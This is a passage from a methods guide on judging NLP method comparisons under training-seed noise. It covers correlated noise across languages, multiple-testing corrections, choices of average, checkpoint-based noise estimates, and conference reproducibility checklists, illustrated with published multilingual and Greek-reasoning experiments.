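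These calculations leave out any noise that the datasets' scores share. The combined training produces one model for all 61 datasets, but Sälevä and colleagues drew each dataset's score separately, as if their noise were independent. If the scores shared all their seed noise, Glot500's gain would be about 2.5 standard errors instead of 3.97.

For a transfer experiment with n runs of each method, an approximate formula covers both the choice of languages and the shared noise:

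Var(gain) ≈ ω²/L + 2σ² · (1 + (L − 1)ρ) / (nL)

Here ω is the standard deviation of the true gain between languages. The formula ignores test-set sampling error and assumes that the languages are a random sample. With ω = 2 and the earlier values of σ = 1.5, ρ = 0.5 and L = 14, the standard error is 0.88 points for five runs per method. Increasing the runs to twenty would reduce it to 0.64, while keeping five runs and testing 56 languages would reduce it to 0.73. If the claim concerns only the fourteen languages tested, the researcher can drop the ω term, and the standard error with five runs is 0.69.

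Sälevä and colleagues call the gain divided by its standard error an "effect size". The usual effect size, Cohen's d, divides the gain by the standard deviation of single scores, so it doesn't grow systematically with the number of runs. In the invented Swahili example, the new method gained 1.0 point with a standard deviation of about 1.14, so d was 0.88. With five unpaired runs per method, the gain was 1.4 standard errors. With twenty runs per method and the same means and standard deviations, it would be 2.8 standard errors, but d would still be 0.88. A figure of 3.97 therefore means that the gain is well established on that benchmark, but it doesn't show that the gain is large.

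### Counting wins by language

Papers often support an average by counting the languages in which the new method scores higher. If two methods are equally good and the languages vary independently, the new one will score higher in at least 12 of 14 languages less than 1 percent of the time.

Such a count is far less convincing when the languages share noise. If a method is no better than the baseline, and the noise is normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between languages, every number of wins from 0 to 14 is equally likely. The method will then win in at least 12 languages one time in five, and in all 14 one time in fifteen.

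One paper can report higher scores than another in most languages even when both use the same method. Keung and colleagues collected XNLI scores for plain mBERT fine-tuning from several papers, and one set was higher than another in 12 of the 14 target languages, by about 1.0 point on average. Differences in training settings may explain part of this gap.

### Testing every language separately

A researcher who counts only significant wins can still be misled by chance. If the methods are equally good and she tests 14 languages at the 5 percent level, she has a 51 percent chance of finding at least one significant difference, assuming the tests are independent. With 100 tests, the chance is 99.4 percent. Correlated tests produce the same number of false positives on average, but more of them occur together, so one lucky run can produce significant differences in several languages.

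Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, propose a count with a known error rate. They ask whether method A is better than method B on at least u of N datasets. If it is, removing any u − 1 datasets must still leave at least one on which A is better. They therefore sort the p-values from lowest to highest, discard the lowest u − 1, and test whether the others contain evidence of any difference. They recommend two ways to do this:

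Bonferroni: p = (N − u + 1) · p₍ᵤ₎

Fisher: p = P( χ² ≥ −2 · Σ ln p₍ᵢ₎ ), summing from i = u to N

where p₍ᵤ₎ is the u-th lowest p-value and χ² has 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. The count is the largest u that passes, provided that every smaller u also passes. At the 5 percent level, the probability of counting too many datasets is at most 5 percent. Bonferroni's method works however the datasets are related, while Fisher's requires them to be independent.

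One of their examples compares two English parsers, Mate and Redshift, on seven genres of text. Mate scored higher on all seven, by 0.4 to 1.0 points.

| At least u genres | u-th lowest p-value | Bonferroni | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.098 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
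| 7 | 0.166 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Two genres are significant on their own. Bonferroni's method supports a claim about only one, while Fisher's supports a claim about five. Fisher's count is higher because seven fairly low p-values are unlikely to occur together by chance, even though most are above 0.05.

Dror and colleagues recommend Holm's procedure for finding which datasets show a difference. It compares the lowest p-value with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here 0.0046 is below 0.05/7 = 0.0071, but 0.0376 is above 0.05/6 = 0.0083, so only the lowest p-value, for magazine text, passes.

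Fisher's method can produce false wins when datasets are related. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons with no real differences, where about two thirds of the test results were correlated. At least one false win appeared in 94 percent of simulations when counting individually significant results, 23 percent with Fisher's method and 5 percent with Bonferroni's. The languages in a zero-shot comparison share a trained model, so a test over runs needs Bonferroni's method or Holm's procedure.

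Both are strict when there are few runs. For 14 languages, the lowest p-value must be at most 0.05/14 = 0.0036. An unpaired permutation test with five runs per method can't give a p-value below 0.008, so no language could pass. With Welch's t-test and seed noise of 0.8 points, the measured gain in a language would have to be about 2.1 points to pass, compared with 1.2 if she tested only that language. It is more efficient to make the average the main test, choose it in advance, and use Holm's procedure for claims about particular languages.

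The direction of each difference also matters. Dror and colleagues compared two part-of-speech taggers, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, in 23 languages. Fisher's method gave a count of 16 languages, and Holm's procedure identified six. MIMICK was ahead in only three of those six (Hungarian, Chinese and Czech) and behind in the other three (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The p-values evidently tested for a difference in either direction. To count wins, a researcher needs one-sided p-values that test whether her method is better. To count losses, she needs a separate analysis in the other direction.

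### Mean, median or geometric mean

The arithmetic mean gives a point the same weight in every language. The median is the middle score, so it doesn't depend on how far the other scores lie from it. The geometric mean is the L-th root of the product of L scores. It weights proportional changes equally, so a rise from 20 to 22 counts as much as one from 80 to 88. In this invented example, a different method scores highest on each average.

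| Method | Scores in five languages | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 85, 66, 55, 24 | **64.0** | 66 | 58.2 |
| B | 75, 74, 72, 60, 30 | 62.2 | **72** | 59.1 |
| C | 70, 66, 62, 58, 50 | 61.2 | 62 | **60.8** |

Sälevä and colleagues compared four language models on XQuAD questions in twelve languages. Two of them, Clarus-7B and gemma2-9B, had almost the same mean score, with Clarus about 0.3 points higher. Each of the two was ahead in six languages, and the differences ranged from 12.6 points in favour of Clarus in Spanish to 9.0 points in favour of gemma in German.

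In 1,000 simulations of new seeds and test samples, Clarus was ahead of gemma in 75.5 percent by the mean and 64.7 percent by the median, but gemma was ahead in 94.9 percent by the geometric mean. These percentages assume that the paper's table of ranks runs from the lowest score to the highest. That reading fits the paper's table of differences, where aya-expanse-8B, which is ranked fourth in every simulation, is far ahead of the other three models on average and ahead in every language.

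The geometric mean is higher for gemma because its scores vary less between languages. For moderate differences between languages, the geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean by about ν²/(2 × mean), where ν is the standard deviation between languages. This was 8.92 points for Clarus and 5.05 for gemma. For any mean below about 87 points, the geometric mean therefore lowers Clarus's score more than gemma's, and the difference is larger than Clarus's 0.3-point lead in the arithmetic mean.

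The choice of average matters less for models that are far apart. In *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) ranked 52 to 96 models per task using 15 ways of combining datasets. The rankings agreed almost perfectly, with an average concordance of 0.986 on a scale from 0 to 1. But two neighbouring models can swap places without changing that figure much, because it covers the whole list.

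The arithmetic mean is a sensible default because readers can compare it with published results. The geometric mean suits someone who cares most about the weakest languages, but a single collapsed run can distort it. For XLM-R fine-tuned separately on each of the 61 entity datasets, the geometric mean had a standard error of 1.19 points, against 0.49 for the arithmetic mean. Researchers should choose the average before seeing the results, because trying three gives a method that is no better than its rival three chances to come out ahead.

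### Losses behind an average gain

An average doesn't show which languages a method makes worse. Across the 23 languages in the tagging comparison, MIMICK's mean accuracy was only 0.14 points higher than its rival's, but it was 3.9 points higher in Chinese and 3.4 points lower in Tamil. The other method is therefore the better choice for a Tamil tagger. Similarly, in the alignment retest, linear mapping raised mBERT's tagging average but lowered the Russian score.

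Score differences on individual languages also contain noise, and the largest ones attract the most attention. *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training* (2021) includes XNLI results for models trained on different source languages. Average accuracy was 60.1 percent with English as the source and 59.9 percent with Spanish. The Spanish-trained model scored 3.1 points lower in Chinese and 2.5 points higher in Greek. Based on the spread in Keung and colleagues' reruns, the difference between two single runs of one method would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points in Chinese. The Chinese loss is about 2.5 times that, which would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference if Chinese had been chosen in advance. But it is the largest of 13 differences, leaving out the two source languages. If the languages varied independently, noise alone would produce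 at least one difference that extreme about 15 percent of the time.

### How many languages count as separate evidence

Averaging over fourteen languages whose seed noise has a pairwise correlation of 0.5 reduces that noise only as much as averaging over 14/(1 + 13 × 0.5) = 1.9 independent languages would. Training more runs deals with this problem, but languages can also provide overlapping evidence in ways that more runs don't change.

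Translated test sets, such as XNLI's, have the same content in every language. If many of the original English sentences happen to suit one method, that method may gain in every language. Dror and colleagues therefore don't count datasets as independent if one is a transformation of another. MLDoc's stories are not translations, so it avoids this problem, but a model's scores in its different languages still share seed noise.

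Related languages also tend to give similar results, because they share vocabulary, grammar or a script. Eight of XNLI's fourteen target languages are Indo-European, including the closely related pairs French and Spanish, Bulgarian and Russian, and Hindi and Urdu. Gains in both languages of a pair are weaker evidence of a gain in Swahili or Thai than gains in two unrelated languages would be. Of the 61 entity datasets, 28 come from two releases of MasakhaNER, a collection for African languages, and nine languages appear in both releases. Drawing at random from the 61 datasets treats the two Yoruba datasets as though they differed as much as a Yoruba dataset and a Finnish one. A researcher can reduce the problem by averaging within each language family first, or by drawing whole families at random instead of single datasets.

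For many languages, there is too little evidence to use any of these methods. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues examined twelve Slavic languages and eight tasks on a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for uses such as search. They called two datasets redundant if the models' scores on them correlated above 0.9. The table gives counts for the 96 combinations of language and task.

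| Datasets available | Combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| One | 35 |
| Several, but all redundant | 6 |
| At least two that are not redundant | 17 |

Only 17 of the 96 combinations of language and task had two datasets that could give different results. One model came first in clustering (grouping similar texts) in all twelve languages, but nine of those results rested on a single dataset each. Another task was finding translated sentence pairs, where one model led in seven languages and another in the remaining five. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues attribute this split mainly to the datasets, because the seven languages largely shared one collection and the other five had only redundant datasets. The seven wins should therefore be counted as closer to one result than to seven independent ones.

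The 0.9 threshold may overstate how redundant datasets are for comparing two similar methods. A correlation over dozens of models mostly reflects the large gaps between strong and weak ones, so two datasets can rank the models similarly overall and still give different results for two methods about a point apart. But when a language has only one dataset, a researcher can't tell whether a gain is specific to the language or to that dataset, however many runs she trains.

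## Comparing methods when models are too large to train many times

Training every method five or ten times is realistic for an encoder such as mBERT, but often not for a large language model. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty copies of a model with 1 billion weights to measure how much its scores vary, which took 23,000 GPU-hours. Many researchers therefore train each method once and repeat only the test, having the model answer the same questions again with new random draws. This takes little compute, but it measures how much scores vary between draws, not between training runs.

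### Answering again and training again

Answer-sampling noise is the variation in one trained model's score when it takes the same test again, whereas seed noise comes from training the model again. Suppose a researcher trains r models with one method and collects k complete sets of answers from each. The variance of the average score is

Var(average) = σ_train²/r + σ_answer²/(rk)

where σ_train is the seed noise and σ_answer is the standard deviation between answer sets from one model. Collecting more answers shrinks only the second term. The table shows this for invented values of 2 points for σ_train and 4 for σ_answer.

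| Trained models | Answer sets per model | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 16 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.4 |

If a researcher calculated a standard error from one model's scores on 16 answer sets, she would get 4/√16 = 1.0 point. This is less than half the true figure of 2.2, because all 16 scores come from the same training run and the calculation leaves out the variation between runs.

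On short tests, answer-sampling noise can be large. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion weights the same mathematics tests 20 times, changing only the sampling seed. Two of the tests, AIME'24 and AMC'23, have only 30 and 40 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points on AIME'24 and 2.5 on AMC'23.

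They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but 15 is too high if the model answers each problem independently, because the standard deviation on 30 problems would then be at most √(0.25/30) = 9.1 points. Elsewhere they describe 15 points as the largest variation on AIME'24 and 13 as the largest on AMC'23, so these figures are probably gaps between the lowest and highest scores. The range of 20 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.7 standard deviations, so a 15-point range would imply a standard deviation of about 4 points, which is still more than most gains researchers want to measure.

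Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten answer sets. If the standard deviation is 4 points, averaging ten sets gives a standard error of 1.3 points. The papers that introduced the models they surveyed had used from 1 to 64 sets. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks lower-scoring tokens, moved average accuracy by up to 15 points, so both methods in a comparison need equally well-chosen settings.

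They also retested several models that other teams had trained further from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model. On AIME'24, all the improvements fell within the range of the base model's scores, so they concluded that the methods don't significantly outperform it. That comparison is too strict if the new scores are averages. With ten answer sets per model and a standard deviation of 4 points between single scores, the gap between two averages has a standard error of 1.8. A gain of 4 points would then be significant, although it lies well within the range of single scores. Even a significant gain would be evidence only about those trained models and wouldn't show that the methods work better in general.

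### Three training runs of a Greek model

Greedy decoding removes random sampling, so any variation between runs comes from training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos used it to test models they had fine-tuned to reason in Greek. When they regenerated one model's answers to 5,156 questions, every answer matched the first run.

Most of their experiments used Qwen3.6, a model from Alibaba with 36 billion weights, of which about 4 billion are active for each token. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on up to 59,107 Greek problems with written-out reasoning, sometimes adding a similar amount of ordinary Greek instruction data. Accuracy on a 1,000-question test of mathematics, commonsense and logic did not improve. They attributed this to the training data and built five more versions of it, but none helped.

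They trained one configuration three times only after that, changing just the seed, which set the starting LoRA weights and the order of the data. The column for the other two subjects is calculated from the overall and logic scores, assuming the three subjects count equally.

| Seed | Overall score | Logic | Average of the other two subjects | Answers without the requested final line | Median length of reasoning |
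|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 86.2 | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 85.3 | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 87.6 | 3% | 152 words |

The overall scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been interpreting differences of up to 6.3 points between two single runs, including one of 3.2. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

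They calculated from the sample-size formula that, with 90 percent power, confirming the larger difference would take about 11 seeds per method and confirming the smaller one about 40. With the more usual 80 percent power, it would take about 8 and 30, which was still more than their budget allowed.

These numbers are very uncertain because three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95 percent interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the standard deviation. Confirming the 6.3-point difference would take three seeds per method at the lower end of that interval and about 400 at the upper end.

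The interval also assumes a normal distribution, which doesn't fit these runs well. Two of them are 0.2 points apart, and the third failed in a distinct way, losing about 20 points in logic and often leaving out the final line that the prompt asked for. When some of a method's runs fail, a researcher needs to know how often that happens as well as how good the other runs are. With one failure in three runs, the 95 percent interval for the failure rate is 1 to 91 percent, which is too wide to be of much use.

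Most of the drop came from logic, where the answer to each question is "true", "false" or "unknown". The logic score is the average of the model's accuracy on the three answer types. In one pair of runs that differed only in the seed, accuracy on "true" items was 84.7 percent in the first run and 17.3 percent in the second, because the second model answered "unknown" instead. Accuracy on the other two types hardly differed. A difference like this lowers the logic score by 22 points and the overall score by 7.5, about as much as the whole range between seeds.

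The 7.7-point range therefore depends heavily on this test's design. Averaged over mathematics and commonsense, the three runs differ by only 2.3 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge that applying the range to other models and recipes is an assumption, and applying it to other tests would be just as uncertain.

They are less careful about differences that look like zero. In one experiment, training on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning gave a score of 69.5, and training on the same number of randomly chosen examples gave 69.0. They conclude that data selection has no effect. But if the standard deviation across seeds is 4.4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 6.2, so the true effect could easily be 5 points in either direction.

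### An effect that appeared across fifteen runs

One accuracy effect held up. Models trained only on the reasoning data scored higher than models that went on to a second phase, which added the ordinary instruction data. The difference between one run of each was 6.3 points, which could have been chance. But Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained six models of the first kind and nine of the second over the whole project, and the averages were 73.6 and 66.7.

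The reasoning-only model scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings. There are 5,005 ways to divide fifteen runs into groups of six and nine, and only about four give a gap this large, so the permutation test has a p-value of 0.0008. Without the test questions that overlapped with the training data, the gap was 5.3 points, with a p-value of 0.016.

The weakness of this result is that the fifteen runs were not designed as an experiment. They used different versions of the training data, and the versions are not balanced between the two groups. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos shuffled the group labels only among runs with the same data version, just 16 arrangements were possible. The actual arrangement had the second-largest gap, which gives a p-value of 2/16 = 0.125. The lowest possible p-value was 1/16 = 0.0625, so this test could not have reached significance at the 0.05 level. The effect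 is also limited to Qwen3.6. With an OpenAI model, the reasoning-only version scored 5.6 points lower, but that comparison used only one trained model of each kind.

A researcher who wants to test three choices, each with two options, and has enough compute for eight runs can train every combination once. Each option is then used in four runs, so the standard error of each effect is σ√(2/4), or 0.71σ. If she instead trained a baseline and three variants that each change one choice, she would need four runs of each, or sixteen in total, for the same precision. This advantage depends on the effects being roughly additive. If a new data mixture helps with only one of the two learning rates, for example, the average effect describes neither case well.

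### Pooling seed noise across methods

Another economy is to repeat seeds for a few methods and apply the result to all of them. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (October 2026), Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut compared 54 tokenizers by training a 1.27-billion-weight model with each. For most tokenizers, they trained only one model. For five of them, they trained extra models with new seeds and pooled the variances:

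s² = Σ (nᵢ − 1) · sᵢ² / Σ (nᵢ − 1)

where nᵢ is the number of runs with tokenizer i and sᵢ is their standard deviation. The denominator is the number of degrees of freedom, here seven, which means that the estimate rests on twelve runs.

With seven degrees of freedom, the 95 percent interval for the true noise runs from 0.66 to 2.0 times the estimate, which is much narrower than with three runs of a single method. Each extra run adds one degree of freedom whichever method it repeats, so spreading the extra runs over several methods keeps the interval just as narrow and may reveal that one method is much noisier than the others.

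The main measure was bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode one byte of text, so lower is better. The table gives the pooled seed noise and the smallest difference between two runs that Meister and colleagues treated as larger than noise. The last two thresholds follow the two-standard-deviation rule given earlier, which makes them 2√2 times the seed noise.

| Outcome | Seed noise | Threshold |
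|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
| Mean of 31 languages | 0.0012 | 0.0034 |
| Held-out text from the training mixture | 0.00041 | 0.0012 |

The threshold for a single language is much too low for comparing two tokenizers, since two runs with the same tokenizer would exceed it about 48 percent of the time. The threshold for the mean is better but still slightly low, because it was calculated as if the seed noise were known. A t-test with seven degrees of freedom would require a difference of 0.0040.

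Of 25 changes to a single design choice, 18 moved the 31-language mean by more than the threshold. At most one or two would be expected to do so by chance. Training the tokenizer only on English produced the largest change, raising the mean by 0.0386, more than twenty times the standard deviation between two equal runs.

For each language, Meister and colleagues compared the spread across all 54 tokenizers with the seed noise, and the spread was larger in all 31 languages. In Chinese it was 0.062, about 27 times the pooled noise. On MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, the spread was larger in 21 of 24 languages. A slightly larger spread in any one language would be weak evidence that the tokenizers differ, because the spread includes seed noise and would exceed an estimate of that noise about half the time even if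 all tokenizers were equal.

The pooled figures also give a rare estimate of how much seed noise the languages share. If the noise in the 31 languages were independent, the seed noise of their mean would be 0.0023/√31 = 0.0004. The observed noise is three times that, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.25 between languages.

Pooling assumes that the methods are equally noisy. The five tokenizers with repeated runs were all trained on data covering all 31 languages, so their results are weak evidence of how noisy a tokenizer trained only on English would be. The seeds also changed only the starting weights, not the data order. If data order adds as much variance as the starting weights, as Dodge and colleagues found when fine-tuning an English encoder, the true noise is √2 times the estimate.

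Pooling over different kinds of language is also risky. Meister and colleagues tested the models on 183 more languages that were mostly absent from training. Over all 214 languages, the seed noise was 0.0146, about six times as large as over the 31 training languages. Researchers studying zero-shot transfer would therefore greatly underestimate the noise if they estimated it from languages in the training data.

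### Late checkpoints as a substitute for new runs

Heineman and colleagues propose estimating noise without any extra training. As pretraining nears its end, a model's scores still go up and down from one checkpoint to the next. For a 1-billion-weight model on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints. They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the last n scores divided by their mean:

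noise = √( Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1) ) / m̄

where mᵢ is the score at checkpoint i and m̄ is the mean of the n scores. A standard deviation of 1 point around a mean of 50 gives a noise of 0.02.

To check whether late-checkpoint noise can stand in for new runs, they used their twenty retrained models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, late-checkpoint noise correlated closely with the noise from starting weights (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86), and with the checkpoint-to-checkpoint variation over a whole run (R² = 0.95).

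These correlations show that benchmarks whose scores vary more between late checkpoints also tend to have more seed noise, but not that the two kinds of noise are the same size. If seed noise were three times the checkpoint noise on every benchmark, R² would be 1, but a researcher who used checkpoint noise in place of seed noise would underestimate the standard deviation across seeds by a factor of three.

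Heineman and colleagues averaged each run's scores over its last checkpoints before calculating seed noise, so their measure of seed noise excludes most of the checkpoint noise. If a paper reports only the final checkpoint, its score includes both kinds of noise, and the standard deviation is about √(σ_seed² + σ_checkpoint²), which is larger than either alone.

They estimate that five checkpoints are enough for a rough figure and that 20 usually bring it within 20 percent of the true value. The second estimate is optimistic because they drew the 20 from the same 30 checkpoints that defined the true value, so the two were bound to agree. With 20 independent, normally distributed scores, the estimate would fall within 20 percent only about 78 percent of the time. Neighbouring checkpoints also share most of their training, so their scores may not be independent.

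Late checkpoints can be used to measure noise, and averaging their scores can reduce it. Unlike weight averaging, this doesn't change the models. Heineman and colleagues used small models trained on 25 datasets to predict which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-weight model. On the average of 30 benchmarks, measured in bits per byte, they predicted correctly for 68.9 percent of pairs using final checkpoints and 71.3 percent using averaged scores.

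All of these experiments concern pretraining, and their results may not hold for fine-tuning. Many fine-tuning schedules lower the learning rate almost to zero, so the last checkpoints hardly differ, whatever happened earlier. A run can also settle on a bad solution and stay there. The late checkpoints of the Greek run with seed 43, for example, could all have scored near 69, with no sign that other seeds reach 76.

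In Schmidt and colleagues' transfer experiments, averaging a run's checkpoints removed most of the seed noise in question answering but none in named entity recognition. Most of the noise in named entity recognition therefore lay between runs and can't be measured from a single run's late checkpoints. This is some evidence for Verma's warning against using variation between checkpoints to decide how many seeds to train.

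Late checkpoints are therefore more useful for finding which benchmarks or languages are noisy than for setting a threshold. A researcher who needs a threshold could train a few seeds on one task, calculate the ratio of seed noise to checkpoint noise, and apply that ratio to similar tasks. The ratio may differ between tasks, as it seems to in Schmidt and colleagues' results.

### Why papers disagree about seeds and test items

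The random seed contributes more noise than the choice of test items in some studies and less in others. In the Greek study, seed noise was 4.4 points, while the test-set sampling error for 76 percent accuracy on 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points. In Meister and colleagues' results on MultiBLiMP, seed noise was smaller than sampling error in 16 of 24 languages.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies changed different things between runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos changed both the starting weights and the data order. Meister and colleagues changed only the starting weights. Hochlehnert and colleagues, and Sälevä and colleagues in their XQuAD experiments, kept the same trained models and only sampled new answers. All of them describe the resulting differences as variation between seeds.

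Test size matters as well, because a longer test reduces sampling error but not the effect of a bad training run. For a score with accuracy p, the two sources are equal when the number of items is

N = p(1 − p)/σ²

with σ, the seed noise, as a fraction instead of in points. For the gap between two models tested on the same items, the number is d/(2σ²), where d is the share of items that only one of them gets right. The table uses an accuracy of 70 percent and a d of 10 percent.

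| Seed noise σ | Where it occurs | Items at which both are equal, one score | Items at which both are equal, gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | XNLI, English, mBERT | 23,300 | 5,600 |
| 0.8 | XNLI, typical language, mBERT | 3,300 | 780 |
| 1.3 | Named entities, typical language, mBERT | 1,200 | 300 |
| 4.4 | Greek reasoning, Qwen3.6 | 110 | 26 |

On XNLI's 5,010 test pairs, the seed is the larger source of variation in a typical target language's score but the smaller source in a single English score. The named-entity row is only a rough guide, because the formula for accuracy doesn't apply to F1.

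A short test also inflates the measured seed noise. If two equally accurate runs disagree on 5 percent of items, their scores will typically differ by √(0.05/30) = 4.1 points on a 30-item test and by 0.3 points on 5,010 items. Seed noise measured on 30 items therefore includes variation that a longer test would mostly remove. Answer-sampling noise shrinks with test length in the same way.

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't help when the model's scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. Heineman and colleagues used a language model to generate a benchmark of more than 30,000 questions and found that it had the highest checkpoint noise of the six benchmarks they compared at different sizes. A sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy, an easier set of science questions, was less noisy than the generated benchmark.

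Changing the measure can help more. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong, while bits per byte on the correct answer also changes with smaller shifts in probability. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, switching to bits per byte raised the ratio of the spread between models to the noise from 1.2 to 7.0. Meister and colleagues probably benefited from the same effect. But an improvement in bits per byte may not raise accuracy, because a model can give the right answer a higher probability and still not choose it.

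### What one run can support

A single training run is enough for a claim about the model it produced, such as one of the models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos released. Supporting such a claim requires many answer sets and a long test.

When each method is trained only once, a claim about the method needs an estimate of seed noise from other runs, such as a pooled estimate or published figures for the same model and task. If that standard deviation (σ) is right, the gap between two single runs must exceed about 2.8σ to be significant at the 5 percent level. With the Greek study's σ of 4.4, the threshold is 12.2 points. A smaller gap is a reason to test the method further.

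Some effects are so large that a precise estimate of seed noise is hardly needed. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.6 wrote its reasoning in Greek for none of 5,156 Greek questions. After fine-tuning, it did so for about 98 percent, and all three seeds gave nearly the same result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos caution that a measure close to its maximum has little room to vary, but seed noise could not plausibly explain a change from 0 to 98 percent.

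Control runs can also strengthen a comparison. In a later experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos took one fine-tuned Greek model and trained it further with reinforcement learning in four ways, using the same data and seed each time. Three versions received rewards for correct answers in the requested format, and the fourth received random rewards.

| Version | Accuracy | Answers without the requested final line |
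|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.7 | 24.1% |
| Random rewards | 74.0 | 22.1% |
| Rewards for correctness and format | 77.2 | 2.5% |
| The same, plus a reward for matching the question's language | 77.2 | 5.6% |
| The same, plus a reward for following language instructions | 77.0 | 2.8% |

The rate of missing final lines had varied between 3 and 41 percent across fine-tuning seeds, so a fall from 24.1 to 2.5 percent between two unrelated runs could have been luck. Chance is a poor explanation here because all the versions started from the same model, the three with real rewards all improved, and the control barely changed.

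They had decided before training not to count any change in accuracy smaller than 7.7 points, so they make no claim about the gains of 3.3 to 3.5 points. This rule may be too strict, because the 7.7 points measure how much scores vary when the whole fine-tuning is repeated, and the four versions share that step. Part of the gain probably comes from answers that the scoring program could now read. Repeating only the reinforcement learning with new seeds would show how much scores vary from that step alone, and each run would take about 78 GPU-hours.

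A researcher who can't train the large model more than once can compare the methods on a smaller one, with several seeds each, but the ranking may not carry over. Heineman and colleagues used models with 150 million weights to predict which of two pretraining datasets would be better at 1 billion. Using the average score on 30 benchmarks, they predicted correctly for 77 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using bits per byte, they predicted correctly for 84 percent. The agreement is probably lower for methods that differ by only a point, because they are harder to rank than pairs drawn from 25 quite different datasets.

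## Reporting a comparison, and judging one reported from a single run

A reader can check a reported gain against the noise only if the paper states how many runs it used, how much their scores varied and how the researcher chose the final model. Two widely used checklists cover these points, but neither requires more than one run.

### What the checklists ask

NeurIPS (2026), a major machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist and rejects papers without one before review. Authors must say whether their paper reports "error bars suitably and correctly defined" or other information about statistical significance. They should state what source of variation the error bars cover, whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error, and how they calculated them. They also answer questions about how they chose their settings, how much compute each run took,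 and whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments.

Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, and the guidelines give the amount of computation error bars require as an example of a good reason. NeurIPS (2022) gave the same example four years earlier.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main language-processing conferences, uses a checklist to ask authors for summary statistics such as error bars. For every result, "it should be clear if it is from a single run", an average or the best of several seeds. Authors also describe how they selected the model, which dataset they tuned on, and how much compute they used for all experiments, including those with unpublished results. Answering "no" to a question is not grounds for rejection if the authors justify it. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper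 Appendices* (2025), accepted papers now include their completed checklists, so readers can see the answers.

In 2021, the NeurIPS question asked about error bars "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times", as Recht (2025) recalls in *standard error of what now*. He thinks this was a reasonable way to check whether a result is stable, and objects to the longer rules that followed. The current question doesn't mention seeds, although the guidelines list initialisation as a possible source of variation. Researchers can therefore answer "yes" if they report a confidence interval over test items from one trained model. ACL Rolling Review also accepts such intervals.

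### Did checklists change practice?

Reporting was poor before the checklists. Of the 194 papers at a 2017 machine-learning conference, 174 had "experiment" in a heading, but Bajgar and colleagues found the phrase "confidence interval" in only 11. The systematic review *NIPS* (2018) found that 32 percent of papers gave confidence intervals and 3 percent ran a formal test against a suitable baseline.

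In *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), the largest study of what happened next, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge analysed 10,405 checklists from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared the answers for accepted papers with an earlier manual check of 50 papers from 2018. Reporting had increased on eight of ten items, including summary statistics such as means and error bars, but then hardly changed between the four conferences.

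Part of the increase may not be real, because the 2018 figures come from people reading the papers and the later ones from authors describing their own, and authors do overstate. At NeurIPS 2019, they claimed to provide code for 38.8 percent of submissions, but reviewers could confirm it for only 27.7 percent. Submissions with "yes" for every item also had a lower acceptance rate than the general trend predicted, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box without checking. The summary-statistics item is also easy to satisfy, since a mean alone counts, and only two of the four conferences asked for the exact number of runs. The study is therefore some evidence that authors report more, but it can't show that they train more runs or make fewer false claims.

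Reviewers have mixed views of the checklists. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 34 percent of reviewers said the NeurIPS 2019 checklist answers helped them evaluate a submission. At two of the conferences in Magnusson and colleagues' study, 77 percent of reviewers found the checklist at least somewhat useful.

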